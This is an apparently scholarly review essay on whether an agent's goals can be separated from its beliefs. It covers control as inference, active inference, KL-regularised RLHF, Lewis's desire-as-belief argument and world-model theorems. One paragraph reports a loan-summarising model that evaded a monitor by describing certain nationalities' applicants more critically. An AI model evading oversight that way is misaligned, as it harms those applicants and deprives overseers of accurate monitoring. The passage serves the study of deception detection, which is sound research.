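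The choice between $R$ and $-R$ may also remain open. A network that minimises a stored cost does the same thing as one that maximises a stored reward with the opposite sign, and the researcher can use either name. The choice doesn't affect engineers who want to redirect the network, because the same edit works under both names, but the sign matters a great deal when a machine is trying to give a person what they want.

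### Predicting what an agent will do next

Bellot and colleagues make the observer's task much easier by assuming that the agent maximises a utility the observer can measure, and that it correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the environment where it was trained. They also assume that some causal model of the world matches its behaviour, but not that it has any particular internal design. Even under these assumptions, the observer may be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new environment.

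In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at the better of two levels. Two world models fit everything in the training data but recommend different treatments for these patients:

| Patients who do well | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In training, on both models | 40% | 60% |
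| With the added drug, on the first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the added drug, on the second model | 80% | 40% |

In training, 40% of patients already had the better blood pressure. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half, which gives treatment 1 a lead of 20 percentage points across the whole population. Nobody saw how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure, and their responses could move the difference by up to 60 points either way. The agent might therefore believe that treatment 1 is anywhere from 40 points worse to 80 points better. If the lead had been the same but only 10% of patients' responses had been unknown, treatment 1 would have been better by at least 10 points, and the observer could have ruled out treatment 0.

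Bellot and colleagues prove general versions of these limits. Observing the agent in more environments narrows the range. If the observer knows that something about certain variables has changed, but not how, they can't rule out any decision. The paper also considers an agent that pursues a proxy for the measured utility. If patients who do well on the official measure have at least a 90% chance of also doing well on the agent's own, the guaranteed minimum for treatment 1's lead drops from −40 points to −64. With no known connection between the two measures, it drops to −100. Beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer. On one common definition, a decision is fair if the person would have fared equally well as a member of another group, and no record of behaviour could show that the agent believes its decisions are unfair in this sense.

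### One number for a language model's belief

These results allow many descriptions of an agent, but they don't show how well a simple one works in practice. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number for how strongly a model believes something could predict its answers to many different questions. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments.

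For each case they asked for 16 answers, of which three were probability judgements and 13 were decisions, such as whether to test the patient. Most of the decisions came in three equivalent forms. They might tell a model to act if the probability was above 20%, tell it to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet that won four points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. An agent that believed the probability was 30% should act in all three.

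A sufficiently flexible formula could hide any pattern of answers in one number, so Smolin and Wilder required a simple relationship. In their main version, the probability that the model takes action $j$ depends on its inferred belief $z$ by

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z),$$

where logit is the logarithm of the odds and $\beta_j$ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. They inferred $z$ from a model's probability judgements and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse.

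For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. In the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance available from all the other answers. Weaker models often needed better odds when a decision was presented as a bet, but this effect mostly disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model for which these results are shown.

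This is good evidence that describing capable models as having beliefs is useful, at least for single decisions about yes-or-no questions. It also shows one way to avoid the umbrella problem, which is to state the payoffs in the prompt. It supports a separation between a model's beliefs and the payoffs in its instructions. The experiment didn't test whether the model has lasting goals of its own, or whether any such goals are separate from its beliefs.

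The belief also does not always belong to the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An observer who wants to predict a model's next answer may therefore need to know what reasoning it has just written.

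Safety researchers need such attributions for more than prediction. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that to test a detector for strategic deception, researchers need examples in which they know a model was trying to create a false belief. They discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded bias against certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe those applicants more critically. It might have been planning to evade the monitor or might just have acquired a reflex. Smith and colleagues suggest changing the circumstances to find out which. For example, researchers could tell the model that the monitor now looks for critical wording. A model planning to evade the monitor should then look for another signal, while one with only a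 reflex would probably keep criticising the same applicants.

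## The view that goals and beliefs are one kind of quantity

In Jeffrey's theory, an observer can describe the same preferences with different combinations of probabilities and values. Some researchers go further and represent goals as probabilities. In their view, someone who reaches for a glass predicts that their hand will be on the glass, then moves to make the prediction come true. Control engineers and neuroscientists have developed separate versions of this idea, and the same mathematics describes a common way of training language models.

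### Choosing by conditioning

Engineers have long noticed that estimation (inferring a system's state from noisy measurements) resembles control (finding actions that lead to good states at low cost). Todorov's *General duality between optimal control and estimation* connects the two by turning costs into probabilities. If $v$ is the lowest expected cost from some state onwards, Todorov treats $e^{-v}$ as if it were the probability of the later measurements given that state.

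Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, use this approach to plan. In one of their problems, a tower of four blocks stands at the first of four places in a ring and has to reach the third in eight moves. They start with a model that moves blocks at random. They then treat the goal as evidence, fixing the final position as if they had already seen the tower there, and calculate which moves probably came before. The most probable sequence puts one block at each place and then rebuilds the tower at the third.

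Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains how to do the same with rewards. He adds a yes-or-no variable $O$, called optimality, to the agent's model of the world, and sets its probability to

$$P(O=1 \mid s,a) = \exp\left(r(s,a)/\alpha\right),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is a number called the temperature. The agent assumes that $O=1$ and uses Bayes' rule to infer what it probably did. This is control as inference. (A probability can't exceed 1, so the rewards can't be positive, but subtracting the highest reward from all of them fixes this.)

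At the fork, where the reward is 10 for going left and 4 for going right, the adjusted rewards are 0 and −6. If $\alpha = 1$ and both turns start out equally likely, their probabilities are proportional to 1 and 0.0025, so the agent goes left 99.75% of the time. At $\alpha = 6$ it goes left only 73% of the time. The optimality variable is just a way of feeding the reward into an inference, and doesn't stand for anything the agent could discover in the world.

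### When the agent conditions on good luck

This works well when each action has a certain result, but chance causes trouble. Suppose a safe action always gives −2, while a risky one gives 0 or −10 with equal chance. The average rewards are −2 and −5, so the safe action is clearly better. With $\alpha = 1$ and both actions equally likely at the start, the probabilities of optimality are

$$P(O=1 \mid \text{safe}) = e^{-2} \approx 0.135, \qquad P(O=1 \mid \text{risky}) = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{0} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-10} \approx 0.500.$$

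Conditioning on $O=1$ therefore gives the risky action a probability of $0.500/(0.500+0.135)$, or about 79%.

The agent has conditioned on things turning out well, which good luck could explain. Given the risky action and $O=1$, it assigns a probability of 99.995% to the good outcome, although the true chance is 50%. Lowering the temperature should bring the agent closer to maximising reward, but it makes the problem worse. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent takes the risky action 96% of the time.

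Levine explains that the agent behaves as if it could influence chance events, with a penalty that depends on how far it shifts their probabilities. In this example, the penalty for turning an even chance into near certainty is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so the risky action appears to be worth −0.69. This would be correct for some problems, but most agents can't change the probabilities of chance events. Todorov's result for systems with discrete states covers agents that set the probabilities of the next state directly and are penalized for any departure from what would have happened anyway. He notes that only some control problems have a matching estimation problem.

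The repair is to hold the dynamics fixed. The agent still looks for the pattern of behaviour that best matches the one it got by conditioning, but it may change only the probabilities of its own actions, and has to leave the coin at 50%. The value of an action then becomes its average reward:

| | Value of safe action | Value of risky action | Probability of choosing risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
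| Plain conditioning | −2 | −0.69 | 79% |
| Dynamics held fixed | −2 | −5 | 5% |

In both rows, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. The remaining 5% comes from the temperature and shrinks as the temperature falls.

Levine shows that the repair is a case of structured variational inference, a standard method that approximates a complicated distribution with the closest one from a restricted family. Here, the restriction lets the agent revise its planned actions on the assumption that it will succeed, but not its predictions about how the world will respond. So although everything is now expressed as a probability, the agent behaves sensibly only if it keeps those predictions separate from its goal.

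An observer could also describe the agent that takes the risky action 79% of the time as having accurate beliefs and liking risk. Suppose it values each outcome at $e^r$, which is 1 for the lucky outcome, almost nothing for the unlucky one and 0.135 for the safe one. If it chooses each action with probability proportional to that action's expected value, its choice probabilities are exactly the same. Its behaviour alone can't show whether it is too optimistic or likes risk.

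### Active inference

Active inference is a theory of the brain associated mainly with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It treats perception, learning and action as inference within a single generative model, which assigns probabilities to observations, to the hidden states that cause them and to the agent's actions. The theory represents preferences as a prior probability distribution over observations. *pymdp* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that assigns a high probability to observing a body temperature of 37 degrees. An agent with this model acts to keep its temperature there.

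To choose a plan $\pi$, the agent compares the expected free energy of the alternatives and favours the lowest. For one time step, the usual formula is

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o|\pi)}\left[\ln \tilde p(o)\right] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{q(o|\pi)}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(s|o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s|\pi)\right)\right].$$

Here $q$ contains the agent's predictions about observations $o$ and hidden states $s$, and $\tilde p$ is its preferred distribution over observations. The first expectation is high when the agent expects the plan to lead to preferred observations. The second is the information the agent expects to gain about hidden states, measured as the KL divergence (how much one distribution differs from another) between its beliefs before and after the observation.

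An agent at the fork doesn't know which path leads to food. It can look at a blank wall or read a notice with "left" or "right" written on it. It slightly prefers the wall, with $\tilde p = 0.4$ for the wall and 0.3 for each version of the notice. Looking at the wall has an expected free energy of $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$. For reading the notice, it is $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$ minus $\ln 2 = 0.69$ for the information, or 0.51, which is lower, so the agent reads the notice. Once the agent knows the answer, the notice provides no more information and its expected free energy returns to 1.20, so the agent looks at the wall.

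Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, compare the two frameworks in the same notation. They find that the frameworks differ mainly in where they encode the goal. Control as inference leaves the world model unchanged and adds the optimality variable, whose likelihood depends on reward. Active inference puts the goal into the model as a prior over observations. This affects how agents explore, because active inference rewards them for gaining information, while control as inference only makes their actions more random. If the goal in active inference is moved from the prior to the likelihood, it matches control as inference when the agent can observe the whole state.

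Millidge and colleagues also suggest a more philosophical difference. They think control as inference keeps accurate perception cleanly separate from control, whereas an active inference agent has a model biased toward predicting that its preferences will come true.

But this bias needn't make the agent expect good luck. The formula uses $q$ to predict what each plan will lead to and $\tilde p$ to score those predictions. Suppose the agent faces the safe and risky actions from before, with $\ln \tilde p$ equal to the reward plus a constant. It expects the risky action to turn out badly half the time, and that action scores 3 worse than the safe one before counting the value of information. If the result also reveals a hidden state with two equally likely values, the information is worth 0.69. An agent that chooses in proportion to $e^{-G}$ then takes the risky action about 9% of the time,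 much closer to 5% than to 79%.

Working software also keeps goals and beliefs separate. In pymdp, a Python library for building active inference agents, the programmer supplies four arrays. A gives the probability of each observation in each state, B gives the probability of each transition under each action, C holds the preferences and D holds the agent's initial beliefs about the state. Heins and colleagues explain that the preferences matter only when the agent is choosing a plan. A programmer could therefore replace C without changing the agent's knowledge in A and B, which makes these agents easier to retarget than many ordinary reinforcement learners. A more recent design in *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) also has separate factors for observations, transitions and preferences, though it has no explicit reward function.

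The forum post *The two conceptions of Active Inference* distinguishes active inference as a general theory of how agents should behave from active inference as a way to build them. Systems with other architectures can also satisfy the general theory. So even if active inference correctly described everything a network did, we still wouldn't know whether the network stored its preferences separately.

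### Expectations that resist evidence

Calling a goal a prediction raises a difficulty, because people should normally revise a prediction that turns out to be wrong. Someone who expects a body temperature of 37 degrees and measures 35 instead shivers and looks for a coat. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* describes this as a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs should change to match the world, while desires are satisfied when the world changes to match them. The paper argues that any explanation of behaviour needs both kinds of state, though they can be unconscious patterns of brain activity rather than sentences in the head.

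Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, accept that active inference has no mathematical term for desire. They distinguish between versions of the theory to show that it doesn't conflict with everyday explanations based on beliefs and desires. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, defends the stronger view that the division between beliefs and desires is unnecessary. He defines desire as a chain of inferences that starts with the agent's general emotional state and ends with how strongly the agent should favour particular courses of action.

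Krupnik may be right that one kind of process is enough to produce both goals and beliefs. But an agent still has to protect some expectations from evidence and revise others. If it gave up its expectation of a 37-degree body temperature whenever it felt cold, it would never warm itself, and if it protected every expectation, it would never learn. Whatever marks certain expectations as protected largely functions as a separate objective.

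### Language models trained with a KL penalty

A language model gives a probability to every possible text, so researchers can describe some kinds of training in the same terms. In a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, they start with a pretrained model $\pi_0$, called the reference model, and train it to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

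The reward $r(x)$ usually comes from another model that predicts which texts people prefer. The penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model, and a larger $\beta$ keeps it closer.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty, the best possible policy would write only the text with the highest reward. This would be true even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best policy is

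$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\left(r(x)/\beta\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This follows because the training objective can be rewritten as $J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states.

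Because the final policy is a product, it doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose a model can answer a certain question politely or bluntly, and $\beta = 1$. All three of these histories lead to the same result:

| Reference model (polite / blunt) | Reward for polite | Reward for blunt | Trained model (polite / blunt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 80% | 1.39 | 0 | 50% / 50% |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% / 50% |
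| 80% / 20% | 0 | 1.39 | 50% / 50% |

Someone who has only the trained model can't tell whether its training favoured politeness, bluntness or neither. The umbrella example has much the same ambiguity, because a change in the probabilities could cancel a change in the utilities. Levine makes a related point about control as inference, where any initial tendency towards some actions can be counted as part of the reward.

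A researcher who also has the reference model can do much better. Rearranging the formula gives

$$r(x) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta \ln Z.$$

For the model in the top row, the logarithms are $\ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92$ for polite and $\ln(0.5/0.8) = -0.47$ for blunt, and their difference is the original 1.39. The last term is the same for every answer to a given question, so it doesn't affect comparisons between answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this relationship to train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the reward is then implicit in how the trained model differs from the reference model.

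The recovered reward is exact only if training reached the best policy, which real training only approximates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain some regularities in how reward grows during training.

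The formula gives the probabilities of texts but doesn't specify how a network produces them. Korbak and colleagues note that sampling methods can target the same distribution without training the model further. The simplest method is to filter the model's output. For the top row, a program could sample answers from the reference model, keep every polite one and keep a blunt one only a quarter of the time. The remaining answers would be 50% polite, as in the trained model. The filter is a separate part that engineers could easily replace. In the trained model, the effect of the reward may be spread over millions of weights or concentrated in a few.

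### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Philosophers have their own version of the question. Followers of David Hume hold that no belief amounts to a desire. An opponent might say that a rational agent wants something exactly as much as it believes that thing to be good. David Lewis called this the desire-as-belief thesis and argued that it contradicts decision theory. If $A°$ is the claim that $A$ would be good, the thesis is

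$$V(A) = P(A°).$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it will snow tomorrow and a 50% chance that snow would be good. They treat the two questions as independent, so the four combinations are equally likely. By the thesis, their desire for snow is 0.5. Lewis also assumed Invariance, the principle that becoming certain of something doesn't change how desirable it is. So if this person learned that it was going to snow, their desire for snow should still be 0.5. It would be, because the two questions are independent and the news wouldn't change how likely they think it is that snow would be good.

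Now a reliable friend tells them that at least one of the two claims is true, which leaves three of the four combinations. Snow is good in two of those three, so the desire for snow rises to 2/3. But snow is good in only one of the two combinations in which it snows, so if the person then learned that it would snow, their desire for it would fall to 1/2, which would violate Invariance. In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Byrne and Hájek stress that the proof also depends on a widely held view of how a rational agent may respond to evidence.

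Several philosophers have attacked Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, show that it is inconsistent with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis used. By a common convention in that theory, whatever is certain has a value of 0, so the value of snow can't generally stay the same once the person is sure of it. Still, without using Invariance, Bradley and Stefánsson refute every version of Lewis's thesis that has only two levels of goodness. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, also considers Lewis's argument unsound, and says that principles Lewis accepted disprove one of its essential assumptions.

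Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, try to avoid the argument by proposing that what is good may depend partly on the agent's state of mind. In that case "snow would be good" can mean something different after the friend speaks, and the two probabilities needn't match. Byrne and Hájek thought that causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about, could also be used to defend the thesis. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, replies that the same problem arises in most versions of that theory, and he objects to the one version where it doesn't.

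Broome's simpler answer, in *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), is that both sides should say a rational person wants something to the extent of its expected goodness, which is consistent with decision theory. If snow has a 30% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing, the desire for it has a strength of 3. This seems the most useful reply, but it doesn't turn desires into beliefs alone, because the calculation uses both the probability of 30% and the value of 10, which can change separately.

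Control as inference avoids Lewis's contradiction because it uses the probability of optimality given an action. In the snow example, the probability that snow would be good, given that it snows, is 1/2 both before and after the friend speaks. But the probability of optimality is computed from a reward that somebody has already chosen, so the method doesn't reduce goals to beliefs about the world either.

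### Looking for a goal among predictions

If a network mixed goals and predictions as plain conditioning does, a probe for its beliefs might also pick up its goals. Researchers could detect this by changing the payoffs and checking whether the predictions change. For the agent with the risky action, changing the payoff of the bad outcome from −10 to −1 leaves the true chance of the good outcome at 50%, and an agent that holds the dynamics fixed will still predict 50%. Under plain conditioning, the inferred chance of the good outcome, given the risky action, falls from 99.995% to 73%. A network whose predictions changed like this would fail the test for separability, because editing its goal would also change its predictions.

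Researchers could also test whether one of the network's expectations is a belief or a goal by presenting evidence against it. The expectation is working as a belief if the network revises it, and as a goal if the network keeps it and acts to bring the outcome about, even if both kinds of expectation look alike in the activations. A false belief could also survive the evidence, so researchers would need to check whether the network acts differently when its usual way of producing the outcome stops working.

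The obvious way to start looking for a language model's aims is to compare the model before and after training on a reward. The difference may show what the training encouraged, but it will miss any aims the model already had from imitating human text.

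## Whether agents have a world model that serves any goal

An agent can pursue a new goal well only if it can predict what will help achieve it. Retargeting an agent therefore depends on what it knows as well as on where its goal is stored. A network might have a world model that works for any goal, or it might have learned only what mattered for the goals in its training. Mathematical results support both possibilities.

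Some researchers have doubted that agents need a world model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but their theorem would count a policy as a model even if it did the same thing in every situation.

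### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an environment with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, which may have several steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of steps in its longest alternative.

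The theorem assumes that, for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible policy would. Anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then estimate each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an action has a 50% chance of leading to some state and the agent is perfect, the error in the estimate of that chance is at most 10 percentage points for goals of depth 51 and 1 point for goals of depth 5,001. At depth 5,001, the error is at most about 3 points even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy. But the agent could treat a rare outcome as impossible, because the error at depth 51 can be 2 points for an outcome with a 1% chance.

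The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time, and a researcher wants to estimate that probability. The researcher has the robot push the door ten times, after using its first action to commit to the door opening either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. With $r = 6$, "at most" would succeed only 35% of the time, so a perfect agent chooses "more than". With $r = 7$, "at most" would succeed 62% of the time, so the agent switches to it. From that switch, the researcher can work out that the door opens between 64% and 74% of the time. More pushes narrow the range, but an imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late.

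Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tried, their agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. But the procedure would be hard to scale up. Even this small environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so testing 50 thresholds for each would take 100,000 questions.

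Short-sighted agents are an exception. If every goal concerns only the next state, an optimal agent has to know which action is most likely to produce that state, but not how likely. A robot whose goal is to get through either of two doors will push the left one whether the left and right doors have a 60% and 50% chance of opening or a 99% and 1% chance. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy can't be used to put any limits on the transition probabilities.

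### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't show whether an agent's goal is separate inside the network, because it assumes that the goal is an input. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes the method as reading off the world model by querying the agent with different tasks. The paper itself instead considers agents that get no task label and have to store what they learn about their situation in memory.

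The researcher also has to know that the agent is pursuing the goal it receives. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues add the third case, deriving a world model from a policy and a goal. Someone who has only the policy still faces the umbrella problem, because different combinations of beliefs and desires could explain the same choices.

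"Contain" is also weaker than it sounds. An enormous table that listed the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy the theorem, although no part of the table predicts anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, and not that the agent uses one to plan. (There is more direct evidence of planning in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.)

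Even a perfect model of this kind might not be enough if the environment changes. Suppose a switch turns on a fan and a lamp together. An agent can predict this, and achieve any goal that involves them, without knowing whether the fan powers the lamp. But if somebody disconnects the fan, the agent won't know whether the lamp will still come on. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

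It also matters which goals the agent has to be good at. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and agents that can't see the whole state. These agents have to succeed at least half as often as the best policy. An agent that can't see the whole state can achieve the goals in the proof by choosing its first action carefully and then moving at random until it happens to have made enough attempts. It only has to understand which alternative is more likely. Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, it might also be able to succeed without knowing the underlying world.

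So the goals in these proofs are close to direct tests of whether an agent knows the transition probabilities. An agent that can achieve all of them must contain those probabilities in some form, but few practical tasks depend on them so directly. A delivery robot may never need to know whether a door opens 65% or 75% of the time if there is a much better route.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes this dependence on the tasks explicit. Its theorems require good performance only on average and cover agents that act at random or can't see everything. If an agent only has to bet on whether something will happen, it only needs to know which side of 50% the probability is on, so a 60% chance and a 90% chance lead to the same bet. To recover the actual probability, researchers have to offer the agent a choice between that bet and lotteries with various known odds. Nayebi concludes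 that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between situations if its goals never test the difference.

Nayebi also proves that when the tasks fall into separate groups, the agent's memory has to preserve the distinctions that matter for each group. Nayebi calls this informational modularity. It concerns what the memory contains, so it doesn't imply that the network stores each group's distinctions in a separate place, or that engineers could edit one group's distinctions without affecting the others.

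### Models shaped by reward

If the goals determine what an agent has to know, engineers can save capacity by leaving out the rest. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recommend this for agents that plan with a learned model. One step of planning takes a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that gives each state a value, and computes

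$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right],$$

where the average is over the actions that the policy might take and the states they might lead to. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same answer for every policy and function in those sets. They may still disagree about which states the actions lead to.

Suppose a robot is in a corridor where the left door leads to a room with apples and the right door to a room with bread. The robot's model predicts that each door is equally likely to lead to either room, so the model in effect merges the two rooms into one.

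| | Left door | Right door |
|---|---|---|
| **What is behind it** | apples | bread |
| **The model's prediction** | 50% apples, 50% bread | 50% apples, 50% bread |
| **Apples and bread both worth 10** | | |
| True value | 10 | 10 |
| Value according to the model | 10 | 10 |
| **Apples worth 0, bread worth 10** | | |
| True value | 0 | 10 |
| Value according to the model | 5 | 5 |

While the two foods are worth the same, the model predicts every value correctly even though it is wrong about both doors. When the apples lose their value, the robot can't use the model to tell which door to choose. Even if the robot stored its new goal completely separately, it would still fail, because its model no longer contains the difference that the new goal depends on.

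A second reward exposes the mistake, because a model that gives the right values both before and after the change has to represent the apples as being behind the left door. More varied behaviour wouldn't have exposed it, since the robot would have received 10 whichever room it visited.

Grimm and colleagues prove a general version of this. As a model has to be right about more policies and value functions, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one, until only the true one is left. Richens and colleagues used an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. In an environment of that size, a full set of transition probabilities contains 1,900 numbers that can vary independently. If the model has to be right about 10 independent value functions, for policies that between them cover every action, at most 1,000 of those numbers can still vary, and with 20 such value functions none can.

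A common approach is to train a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible, but the best predictions overall don't always lead to the best decisions. Researchers call this problem objective mismatch. For example, a robot's model might have room to learn either how the leaves move outside a window or whether a door is locked. Predicting the leaves could improve the model's average accuracy more because they change all the time, but only the lock affects where the robot should go.

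Grimm and colleagues prove that the most accurate predictor in a class of models can get the values wrong even when another model in the class gets them exactly right. In their experiments, agents had to move between four rooms, catch a falling ball or balance a pole on a cart. Value-equivalent models led to better performance than models trained only for accurate predictions, especially when the models had little capacity. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise presents ignoring whatever is irrelevant to the task as an advantage, which it is as long as the task stays the same.

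### MuZero's model

MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi, is the best-known system with a model of this kind. Its search uses three networks instead of the rules of the game. The first turns the current position into a list of numbers called a latent state. The second predicts the next latent state and the reward from a latent state and an action. The third predicts the value of a latent state and which actions are promising. MuZero uses these predictions to search through possible futures before it acts.

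To train the model, a program takes a stretch of real play and encodes its first state. It then feeds the real actions into the model for several steps, without showing it the later states, and adds up three errors at each step $k$:

$$L = \sum_k \left[\ell_r(\hat r_k,\, r_{t+k}) + \ell_p(\hat p_k,\, p^{\text{search}}_{t+k}) + \ell_v(\hat v_k,\, v^{\text{target}}_{t+k})\right].$$

The first term compares the predicted reward with the real one. The second compares the predicted probability of each action with how often the search tried that action at that point. The third compares the predicted value with the rewards over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that. No term compares a latent state with the agent's later observations, so the training does not directly teach MuZero to distinguish the apples from the bread.

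In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how well such models evaluate different policies, or ways of behaving. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards the models predicted for different policies with the rewards those policies would really earn.

MuZero's learned models were generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and they did worse the more a policy differed from the one that collected the training data. This limited how far planning could improve on what the agents already did. The search partly hid this weakness by favouring actions the network already rated highly, for which the model was more accurate. He and colleagues speculate that the model may mainly give MuZero a more powerful way to represent values and policies.

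Their agents still scored substantially better with search-based planning than without it. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) had found that planning mainly helped MuZero learn, and in most domains made little difference after training.

He et al. changed the behaviour but kept the rewards the same, whereas a new goal would usually change both. MuZero's model also predicts rewards, so an engineer can't give it a new objective just by supplying different values for the same predicted states. The engineer would at least have to train a new reward predictor, and the latent states might not contain the information it needs.

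### Predicting observations, and successor features

One remedy is to train the model to predict what the agent will see as well as how much reward it will get. Agents in the Dreamer family work this way and learn their policies from sequences the model generates. If apples and bread look different, the model is penalised for confusing them even while they are worth the same. But He and colleagues note that predicting whole images takes a lot of capacity and that much of the detail is irrelevant to the task, which brings back the problem with the leaves.

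*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* trained MuZero to also predict its observations, which made its model slightly more accurate but didn't change its behaviour much. That isn't surprising if it had already learned from the rewards most of what it needed for its tasks. The extra knowledge should help more when the goal changes. Even then, the model can only have learned about places the agent visited, so an agent that never opened a door won't learn from predicting images that there is bread behind it.

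Another remedy is to store the agent's predictions separately from its rewards, as the successor representation does. With successor features, the agent predicts how much it will encounter of certain features, such as apples, bread and coffee, instead of how often it will visit each state. If the reward is a weighted sum of these features, with weights $w$, then

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w,$$

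where $\psi^\pi$ is the total of each feature that the agent expects after taking action $a$ and then following policy $\pi$. An engineer can change $w$ and get new values at once.

But the predictions still depend on the old policy. Suppose the left path leads to a kitchen where the agent can take apples or bread, and the right path leads to coffee. At first, apples are worth 10, bread 4 and coffee 6, so the agent's policy is to take the apples. Then the value of apples drops to 0 and the value of bread rises to 10.

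| Path | Apples | Bread | Coffee | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The agent now turns right and gets 6, although it could have gone left and taken the bread for 10. Its reward weights are separate and up to date, but its stored predictions are for a policy of always taking the apples. If it had also stored predictions for a policy of taking the bread, it could compare the two and start with the better one. How many new goals it can handle therefore depends on which policies it has stored predictions for.

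### How broad a model has to be

The theorem of Richens and colleagues and the example with the two doors are consistent because they involve different goals. The theorem's agent has to do well at goals that depend on every transition probability, while the robot in the corridor has only one reward, which never depends on which food is in which room. In both cases, the agent's model has to be about as broad as the set of goals it serves.

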